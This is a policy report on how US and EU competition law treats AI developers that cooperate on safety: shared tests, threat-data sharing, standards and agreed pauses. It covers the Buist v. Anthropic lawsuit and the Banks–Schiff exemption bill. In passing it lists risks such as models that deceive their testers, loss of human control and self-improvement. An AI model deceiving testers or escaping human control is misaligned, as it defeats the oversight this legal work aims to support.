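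Controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. Its government is unlikely to welcome inspectors into its data centres while the US is trying to keep chips out of them. So far the two countries have agreed on much easier steps. In September they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline helps after an accident but can't show whether anyone has slowed down. In November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details.

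Hostile countries have accepted more intrusive checks before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned some kinds of missile, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They examined departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but didn't need to learn how the permitted missiles worked. Inspectors could similarly count the chips in large data centres and measure the centres' power use without seeing any model. But AI progress can be harder to detect than a missile leaving a factory. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Inspectors who counted chips could confirm that China had stopped its largest training runs, but not that its researchers had stopped using AI to improve AI.

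## What competition law forbids and allows

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, so AI developers would have to consider it before slowing down together, even if they trusted each other. Most of the safety cooperation they have tried so far is probably legal, but an agreed slowdown is much harder to defend. In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had made such an agreement.

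### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company doesn't violate Section 1 by delaying a model on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

Companies can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In the 1930s the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew its rivals had received the same request. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a common plan.

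Acting alike isn't enough to show that rivals made an illegal agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted one company's chief executive as saying publicly that competing in a neighbour's territory might make a quick profit but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. Since then, plaintiffs' complaints have had to include facts that make an agreement plausible.

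An offer that nobody accepts doesn't violate Section 1, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue it under a different statute. In 2006 Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers, settled an FTC complaint that it had used a call with stock analysts to invite its only major rival to stop competing on price. A chief executive who publicly offers to slow down if others do therefore takes some legal risk, even if they all ignore the offer.

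### Two tests

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors without considering any justification. This per se rule normally covers agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The Justice Department can also prosecute the worst cases as crimes, and individuals can be sentenced to up to ten years in prison.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. The law professor Michael Carrier studied cases from 1999 to 2009 and found that plaintiffs failed at the first step in about 97% of them, so the choice of test often decides who wins.

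An output limit can be illegal even when courts judge it under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, once limited how many football games each college could televise. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright because they are so likely to harm competition. It applied the rule of reason only because colleges can't sell football at all without agreeing on some things, such as the rules of the game, and it still struck the limits down. AI developers can each sell a model without agreeing on anything, so they would find it harder to avoid the per se rule on this ground.

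Safety may not count as a defence even under the rule of reason. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethics code that forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers into cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so courts couldn't consider whether it made engineering less safe. The Court added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

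That is a problem for AI developers, because the main argument for pausing together is that competition makes them careless. Felstead (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026) doubts that courts would accept that argument. But he accepts that a judge might be more lenient about frontier AI, where the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies.

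### Five forms of cooperation

No court has ruled on any of these forms for AI developers, so the ratings below are rough inferences from older cases.

| Form | Legal risk in the US | What raises the risk | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Low | Including launch dates or prices, or agreeing whom to refuse as a customer | Sharing only technical details and letting each company decide how to respond |
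| Joint testing | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | Showing product plans to a rival's commercial staff | Using a neutral tester, and keeping decisions about release separate |
| Common standards | Low to moderate | Letting founders control the vote, or getting buyers to shun those who fail | Open membership, a right of appeal, and freedom to exceed the standard |
| Release norms | Moderate, or high if they fix dates | Agreeing when to launch or what to leave out | Agreeing on tests and letting each company choose its own date |
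| Agreed pause | High | Mutual promises with penalties | A narrow trigger, a short duration and an independent judge |

Sharing threat data is the safest form of collaboration because a warning about a jailbreak helps every company improve its product and restrains none of them. The Frontier Model Forum's channel for such warnings does not cover commercial plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google need to take more care when they exchange information about distillation. They run little risk if they share signs of copying and each decides separately whom to block. But if they agreed that all three would refuse to serve a suspected copier, that company could accuse them of a group boycott.

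Joint testing resembles joint research, which US law treats fairly leniently. But a rival that tests an unreleased model learns about a product it will soon compete against, and might exaggerate that product's flaws. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used the society's authority to cast doubt on a competitor's safety device for boilers. A tester that sells no models has less reason to exaggerate flaws.

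Safety standards can also exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that the National Fire Protection Association might approve plastic pipes in its model code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies, though it accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition when the bodies that set them use fair procedures. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be at legal risk if its founders wrote rules that their open-weight competitors couldn't meet.

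The legal risk of joint testing also depends on what happens to a company that fails the test. An association of gas companies tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. A manufacturer whose burner failed alleged that the gas companies then refused to supply gas for it, and in 1961 the US Supreme Court allowed its case to proceed. Publishing an AI developer's bad result carries much less legal risk than agreeing with cloud companies to stop serving that developer.

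Release norms range from fairly safe to very risky legally. If developers agree to run a bioweapons test before every launch, each can still launch as soon as its model passes. An agreement that nobody will launch before March limits output directly and would look much like the carmakers' alleged agreement on when to install pollution controls.

Government encouragement doesn't make such an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of their plan and approved it. The Supreme Court ruled that this approval gave them no immunity. The ruling could matter for the pause in cryptography research that the National Security Agency reportedly requested in the autumn of 2026. If each company complied separately, there was no agreement between competitors, but if they promised each other to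 stop, the agency's request alone probably wouldn't protect them.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead assesses the versions that Alaga and Schuett proposed. When each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. When developers promise each other to pause, a court could treat the promise as a bare agreement to limit output and apply the per se rule. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

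The same problem could affect the clause in OpenAI's Charter about helping a safer competitor. Felstead points out that OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but helping a rival presumably requires the rival's consent. Once the two companies settled the details, they would have an agreement that removed one of them from the market.

### Why a good pause is easy to prosecute

The features that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. A company will stop only if it believes its rivals will, so it wants a firm commitment from them. That commitment would be the agreement a plaintiff must prove under Section 1. The company also wants notice when a rival's model fails a test, which means competitors would be discussing future products. Inspectors' reports would show a court what each company had promised and done, and penalties for leaving early would show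 that none had felt free to continue.

Economists explain price-fixing cartels with the same repeated game that explains cooperation on safety. Cutting prices corresponds to racing, and a cartel lasts longer when its members can quickly detect and punish cheating. Judges therefore treat monitoring and punishment among competitors as signs of a cartel. Under the per se rule, a developer can't defend an agreement by showing that its purpose was different from a cartel's.

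Removing these features reduces the legal risk but also makes the pause less reliable. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic have carried out alone include no promise to a rival and no penalty, so they are the safest legally, but a competitor can't count on them to last.

Using an auditor as an intermediary solves only part of this. The retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toymakers, one by one, to limit what they sold to discount warehouses. Several agreed on the condition that their competitors would too, and the retailer passed assurances between them. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toymakers had in effect agreed with each other. An auditor that told Anthropic "OpenAI will stop if you do" would play the same role as the retailer.

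A better design would have each developer promise an auditor that it will stop if its own model fails a test, regardless of what the others do. The auditor could publish the results, and the other developers could each decide how to respond. Developers would no longer promise to stop when a rival's model fails, so a careful company would lose its protection against falling behind. The design would still help with a capability that every frontier model is about to reach, because each model would soon fail the same test.

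### The case that safety cooperation is legal

Safety cooperation can benefit the people who buy AI products, and courts weigh such benefits under the rule of reason. Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is. Shared tests let them compare models, which gives developers more reason to compete on safety. When developers share jailbreaks with each other, all of their products become harder to abuse. Both are arguments that cooperation improves competition, whereas the engineers argued that competition itself was dangerous.

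The Supreme Court has been receptive to a similar argument. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), it considered an association's limits on how dentists advertised prices and quality. The majority thought the limits might prevent deception and help the market work, because patients find it hard to judge dental care, and it told the lower court to look more closely before condemning them. In 1993 a federal appeals court also sent back a ruling against the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had agreed with other universities on how to award financial aid, and told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had given poorer students more choice.

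These cases strongly support shared tests and information. They support a pause less well, because a pause would temporarily leave buyers with less capable models and would mostly benefit the public. Developers could argue that customers value a model that its maker can control, or that one disaster would destroy demand for everybody's products. They could also argue that courts should apply the per se rule only to practices that judges know well, and that judges have no experience of pauses triggered by dangerous capabilities.

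An agreed waiting period might be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a ban on launches, because developers could still sell their new models immediately. A court would have to decide whether slower research counts as a limit on output. It might well decide that it does, since future customers would get improvements later, but this is less clear than for an agreed launch date.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

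The first court test may come from *Buist v. Anthropic*, which four subscribers filed on September 18, 2026 in federal court in the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the US who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they accuse the four developers of violating Section 1.

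The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say the proposal was Amodei's essay of September 12. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the replies that the plaintiffs treat as acceptance. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and committed OpenAI to the plan's first step, and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had been meeting since July.

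The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against four AI developers complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by replacing individual accountability with "collective restraint" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

The harm they claim is unusual because no price went up. They argue that a subscription buys access to continuing improvements, so subscribers who pay the same for slower improvement are being overcharged. They concede that no product has been affected yet, since the alleged agreement was only days old when they sued. They ask for triple damages and an order ending the agreement.

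Plaintiffs in a Sherman Act lawsuit are using AI executives' public remarks about the law as evidence against their companies. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and Altman's as evidence of intent. If that argument succeeds, companies will avoid asking in public whether their plans are legal.

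The developers' answers were due on October 14 and 15. As of early October, the court had scheduled its first case conference for December 23. No ruling had been reported by early December. The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, but they could raise several defences.

The developers can deny that they agreed on anything. Altman's specific commitment was to admit embedded evaluators, which doesn't limit output, and saying that the industry should slow down is not a promise to do it. Amodei's essay also called for coordination that he thought would need government support, so the replies may show only that the four men wanted an agreement. The plaintiffs have stronger evidence than those in *Twombly* because the executives were answering a specific proposal, which the plaintiffs could compare to the cinema manager's letters. But the film distributors went on to impose the restrictions,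 whereas nobody has shown that the four developers slowed down together.

The claim of harm looks even weaker. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes it hard to argue that subscribers were getting slower progress. The plaintiffs could reply that progress would otherwise have been faster still. Anthropic's later delay in pretraining might help the plaintiffs, particularly since OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits on the same day, but each company can answer that it decided alone.

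The plaintiffs may also be unable to base liability on some of their evidence. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. This protection should cover the July statement in which senior staff of several developers asked for government help with a slowdown, but it wouldn't cover a private agreement to slow down in the meantime.

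Subscribers' antitrust claims can fail early. In September a California federal judge dismissed one that ChatGPT users had brought over Microsoft's cloud deal with OpenAI, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports. That claim rested on a different theory from the one in *Buist*, so its dismissal is weak evidence of how *Buist* will end. On the public evidence, the *Buist* plaintiffs have a respectable theory of how the law would classify an agreed slowdown, but a weak case that one happened and hurt them.

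### Why legal fear can stop legal conduct

A company found liable in a private antitrust case pays three times the harm it caused, plus the plaintiff's legal fees. Congress chose this rule because conspiracies are hard to detect, so the damages for those that are caught have to make up for some that aren't. The rule also frightens companies whose conduct is probably legal.

Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, so together they lose $120 million a year, which the court triples to $360 million. If there are four defendants, each is liable for the whole amount and can't make the others contribute. If three of them settle for $20 million each, the court subtracts their $60 million after tripling, and the fourth faces $300 million. This puts pressure on every defendant to settle early, even one with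 a good defence.

Suppose a company could save $5 million through a safety arrangement, but its lawyers think there is a 2% chance that it will end in a $360 million judgment. The expected loss is $7.2 million before legal fees, so the company declines, even though its lawyers think a judgment is unlikely. The public might gain far more than $5 million from the arrangement, but the company doesn't count that gain.

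Reassurance from federal officials can't remove this risk. Felstead notes that state attorneys general don't have to follow the federal government's decisions about whom to pursue. Private plaintiffs don't either, as *Buist* illustrates.

### Has it deterred anyone?

There is little evidence that competition law has stopped AI developers from cooperating on safety. Felstead suggests that it kept unreleased models out of the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is conjecture, and both companies had strong commercial reasons to hide those models. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how" developers can work together on standards. Legal caution probably delayed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share threat data, but the members still signed it.

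Companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request is better evidence that their lawyers are worried. But an exemption would benefit them whether or not current law is holding them back, and antitrust is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to slow down.

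Altman's statement that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption and the three companies' continuing talks about a standards body are evidence against the theory of deterrence. Amodei's shift in emphasis after the lawsuit, from an agreement among developers to legislation and steps that Anthropic would take alone, does fit the theory. A careful lawyer would advise such a shift, but a person who had always wanted a law might also make it, and the pace of AI progress had given Amodei other reasons to hurry.

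GARM, the advertisers' group that X sued, is still the clearest example of litigation ending cooperation. Litigation therefore probably threatens small non-profits that run shared tests or standards more than it threatens large AI developers.

Even without antitrust law, the companies' distrust of each other and fear of outside competitors would still be obstacles, particularly to a pause. The law's main effect is probably to prevent the detailed private talks in which companies might begin to overcome them.

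### The European rules

American developers that sell in the European Union must also follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control" production or technical development. A joint pause fits that wording closely. The European Commission can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

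Unlike the Sherman Act, the treaty contains a written exception. Companies can keep a restrictive agreement if they prove that it meets four conditions:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
4. The companies don't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

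Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield applied these rules to AI in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They examined many of the forms of cooperation researchers had proposed, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing, and found that some could conflict with EU law. They thought developers could avoid much of the conflict through careful design and early contact with regulators. Their analysis is still a good guide to the basic rules, but three later developments change how it applies.

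Since the European Commission's July 2021 decision against the German carmakers, AI developers can no longer assume that an agreement is lawful just because it does not concern prices.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, adopted in June 2023, include a chapter on sustainability agreements that gives some protection to shared standards. A standard must be voluntary and open to everyone, and must leave companies free to go further. Participants must share no more sensitive information than necessary and give outsiders fair access to the results. Either their combined market share must be at most 20% or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The leading AI developers together would surely exceed 20%, so their standard would have to meet the condition on price and quality. A common test for bioweapon risk could plausibly do so,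 but a pause probably couldn't, because its purpose is to hold back what the products can do.

It is unclear whether AI safety counts as a sustainability issue. The guidelines' examples include pollution, human rights and animal welfare, and the list is open-ended. The guidelines are also stricter about loose contacts between competitors than the text of the Sherman Act. A company can break EU law just by accepting a competitor's sensitive plans without objecting, and public announcements can sometimes serve as a signal between rivals.

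In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed another defence. In *Wouters* (2002), it had let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule served a legitimate public purpose. In *European Superleague*, the Court held that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Developers that agreed to limit technical development would therefore probably have to satisfy all four conditions of the written exception.

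Safety could count as technical progress, but "consumers" means mainly the people who buy the products concerned. The 2023 guidelines let companies count wider benefits to society only where the people who benefit substantially overlap with the buyers. This is a problem for a measure that mainly protects bystanders, but less so for one that guards against a global catastrophe, which would harm nearly all the buyers too.

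Developers would have more trouble proving that a joint restriction is indispensable. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused alone, and a regulator could ask why they need an agreement to do it again. The developers would have to show that the pauses they could sustain alone were too short to make their models safe.

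## Guidance, exemptions and legal mandates

A company's lawyers would worry less about joint safety work if the government told them in advance what it would tolerate, or if Congress changed the law. The possible measures range from a published statement of enforcement policy to a statute that orders every developer to pause. The lighter measures can be adopted faster, but they protect companies from fewer lawsuits and don't make an agreed slowdown legally safe. In July 2026 four members of Congress introduced an antitrust exemption that would cover slowdowns, but it had not become law by early December.

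| Route | What it could cover | Time needed | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Sharing, testing, standards | Months | Suits by states and private plaintiffs |
| Business review letter | One plan, described in advance | Usually months | The same, plus a change of mind by the department |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, some standards work | Notice within 90 days of signing | Suits for actual losses, and any limit on output |
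| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Cyber threats | None, while the Act is in force | Warnings about other dangers |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Whatever the government approves for national defence | About three months in 2020 | Anything outside the approved plan |
| Banks–Schiff bill | Sharing and slowdowns, for six kinds of risk | An act of Congress | Companies that can't prove their purpose |
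| Legal mandate | Whatever the law orders | An act of Congress, then time to set it up | Private agreements that go further |

### Guidance from the agencies

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One zone was for competitors with at most 20% of the market between them. Another was for joint research, provided that at least three other independent groups could do similar work. A safety project by three frontier developers might have qualified for the research zone. Neither zone applied to agreements that are illegal per se, so an agreement to pause development would not have qualified.

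The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they were out of date. Felstead notes that Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines and took comments for two months.

In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, asked the agencies holding the inquiry to protect collaboration on AI safety testing and technical standards, among other things. Abbott argues that uncertainty is unusually harmful in a new industry, because companies drop useful projects and nobody sees what was lost. But the proposed protection excludes "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation", so it wouldn't cover a simple agreement to slow down. Abbott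 also wants to protect companies that jointly secure land and electricity for data centres, which would speed up AI development.

RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others also asked for guidance on AI, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The article comes from people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the July exemption.

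The usual model for antitrust guidance on sharing AI safety information is a 2014 statement by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, issued when companies worried that warning each other of cyberattacks could create antitrust problems. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recounts that the agencies called such sharing "highly unlikely to lead to a reduction in competition". They reasoned that technical details about an attack are very different from prices or business plans. This reasoning applies well to a report about a jailbreak, but less well to a warning about a dangerous new capability, which can reveal a company's next product.

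Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though judges may find it persuasive. A later administration can also withdraw it, as happened in 2024.

### A letter about one plan

Companies that want a more specific answer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe a planned arrangement, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The department remains free to sue later, though it says it has never brought a criminal case against a company that had fully disclosed its plan. In 2000 it told an electricity research institute in such a letter that it would not challenge a plan to share information about cyber threats.

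Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow when a flaw affects several models at once. A review would be too slow for a single warning, but the companies could get a letter covering a whole reporting channel before they need it. The department can also work faster. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised answers within a week of receiving the necessary information, and in April 2020 the department cleared a plan by five medical distributors to work together on supplies.

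A letter would suit a shared auditor or a common set of tests, which companies would plan in advance and use for years, much better than it would suit a pause. The department would probably decline to approve a plain limit on output such as a pause, and because it publishes requests and replies, plaintiffs could later quote the refusal, so a cautious lawyer might advise against asking.

### Smaller damages for joint research

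The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects companies in private lawsuits, which guidance can't do. Courts must judge the joint ventures it covers by the rule of reason, even in cases under state antitrust laws. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, not three times as much.

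In the earlier example, a company gave up a $5 million benefit for fear of a lawsuit. Without the tripling of damages, its expected loss would fall from $7.2 million to $2.4 million, so it would go ahead.

The Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. A contract like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in early 2026, to test each other's models, might well have qualified. Just Security argues that the Act will rarely help, because AI researchers need to contact each other quickly and without a formal contract. But some cooperation is already formal, including the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement.

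In 2004 Congress extended the Act to organisations that develop standards. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. A Standards Authority controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could fail this test. Even if it passed, the protection does not extend to participating companies, so the three founders would still be exposed to triple damages.

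The Act does not protect an agreement to pause, because it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, under a process that is public, time-limited and open to review.

### Two exemptions that already exist

The agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats did not reassure companies enough, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other counter them, for cybersecurity purposes. This exemption clearly covers information about an attempt to steal a developer's model weights, but mostly doesn't cover evidence that a model can help build a biological weapon or deceives its testers.

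The Act is also an unreliable legal basis for collaboration. Congress let it lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, then kept it in force with short extensions. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, which has the same initials as the Act, had helped delay a longer renewal. A draft AI bill would extend the Act through fiscal 2035.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers broader protection, but only for arrangements the government wants. If the president finds a direct threat to national defence, officials can invite companies to form a voluntary agreement. The attorney general must conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the meetings. The companies then have a defence against antitrust claims over what they do under the agreement. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this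 procedure to coordinate medical supplies. It held a public meeting in May and had an agreement in place in August.

The government has mainly used such agreements to increase the supply of something, such as ships or protective equipment. The statute doesn't limit them to that purpose, so officials could try to use one for a slowdown, though nobody has tested this in court. The pause in cryptography research that the National Security Agency reportedly requested in 2026 was a natural candidate for a formal agreement, which would have protected the companies much better than an informal request. There is no public sign that the government used one. It is much less likely to use one for a general slowdown while the president opposes slowing down.

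### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to create an AI-specific exemption. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a House version. Claims Journal described the bill as an exemption for sharing information, while *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage.

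The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about certain risks. It would also let them "coordinate or enter into agreements" to reduce those risks by delaying or limiting the release, use, development or training of AI. Before starting such a delay, they would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction.

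The covered risks are theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of human control over an AI system; self-improvement that could lead to any of these; and certain weaknesses to unauthorised access. Companies could therefore agree to wait before using a new model in their research, if they could show that waiting reduced such a risk. They couldn't use the exemption to agree on standards for political bias, the sort of subject that made the advertisers' alliance controversial.

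Just Security gives a more modest example. A 2026 executive order asks developers to let the government review frontier models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow a longer review, but any company that did so alone would lose time to its rivals. Under the bill, they could all agree on 60 days.

Later versions of the proposal gave slowdowns more protection. Latta's version from June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), and a Senate amendment of July 13 in the Congressional Record (2026) covered only exchanges of information or assistance for coordinating a delay. The July 23 bill also covers the agreement itself, which matters because a company that stops needs a commitment from its rivals. Latta's version required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC, and let either agency ask a court to stop companies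 that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." The July 23 bill leaves out the FTC, and the Justice Department could stop a pause only if the companies failed to prove their purpose or the pause was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

### Two problems with the bill

The exemption might be of limited use to companies. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct could serve any other purpose. A pause can also save money on computing or preserve a leader's advantage, and plaintiffs would search the companies' emails for evidence that they paused for those reasons. Courts usually settle such questions after both sides have exchanged evidence, so a lawsuit like *Buist* could still last for years. European law would still apply, because Congress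 can't exempt anyone from it.

Customers would have little protection against a pause that went on too long. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department but wouldn't need its approval, and the notices would be exempt from public disclosure. The bill has no expiry date and sets no maximum length for a pause. If a pause reduced a covered risk, the department couldn't stop it merely because it harmed customers too much.

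Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and boycotts, but in the text that prohibition applies only to sharing information. A price-fixing agreement still wouldn't qualify as a delay or limit on AI, but a joint refusal to serve a suspected copier might, since it limits who can use the models.

Congress could fix most of this without weakening the useful part. It could require the companies to publish a summary of each notice, and make every pause end after, say, 90 days unless an outside body agreed that the danger remained.

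### The bill's progress

The Senate and House versions, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914, both went to their chambers' judiciary committees. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) showed no further action in the House by late August. The sponsors had also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senators had secured a narrow version in that bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version of the bill on December 8 and still had differences to settle. The exemption can become law through the defence bill only if the final text includes it.

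Google is the only frontier developer among the bill's supporters listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). The others include several AI safety groups and the health sector's information-sharing centre. The Trump administration has been less receptive to the companies' request for an exemption, calling it "moat-digging", according to Law360.

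### A law that orders the pause

If Congress ordered every developer to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, each company would be obeying the law, and a plaintiff would have no agreement to challenge. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), where a landlord and others argued that the city's rent ceilings amounted to price-fixing. The Court disagreed because the city had imposed the ceilings and the landlords had not agreed to anything. A mandate would avoid the same problem in Europe, where the antitrust ban also applies to agreements.

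A state could order a pause too, but an industry body that decided the details might not be immune from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board immunity because the state had not actively supervised it. If California let the planned Standards Authority decide when a pause should end, state officials would need the power to review and reverse its decisions.

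A mandate would also bind developers that don't want to slow down. An exemption would let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pause together, but a single rival that didn't share their concerns could still put them back under pressure to compete.

The drawback of legislation is that it takes time. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. A law can also take many months to come into force after it passes, as most of the SAFE AI Act would. A mistake in a statute is harder to correct than one in a voluntary agreement, and it binds everybody.

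Few of the bills would order a slowdown. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's bill would set up pre-deployment tests for frontier models, and the AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to throttle or shut down their most powerful systems. The Kill Switch Act would make a pause easier to carry out but wouldn't require one. Amodei's proposed waiting period would require a pause, but it is still an outline.

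### What the two sides disagree about

People who disagree about an antitrust exemption are often talking about different kinds of cooperation. Claims Journal reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, saw no need for a waiver for his company's talks with Anthropic and Google. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety, and government support for limits on the pace of progress. In November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, doesn't name the experts or say how many there were, so their reasons are more informative than the tally. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure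 safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

| | Cooperation they have in mind | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Lehane | Present talks on safety | No exemption |
| Amodei | Some safety conversations, and limits on pace | A waiver and government support |
| Just Security | Sharing, limited releases, longer government testing | The Banks–Schiff exemption |
| Most of the Chamber's experts | Slowing or coordinating new capabilities | Guidance |
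| Hanley and Rao | Talks about pacing | No exemption |

Lehane and Amodei can both be right, because talks about tests and standards carry much less legal risk than an agreement to limit the pace of progress.

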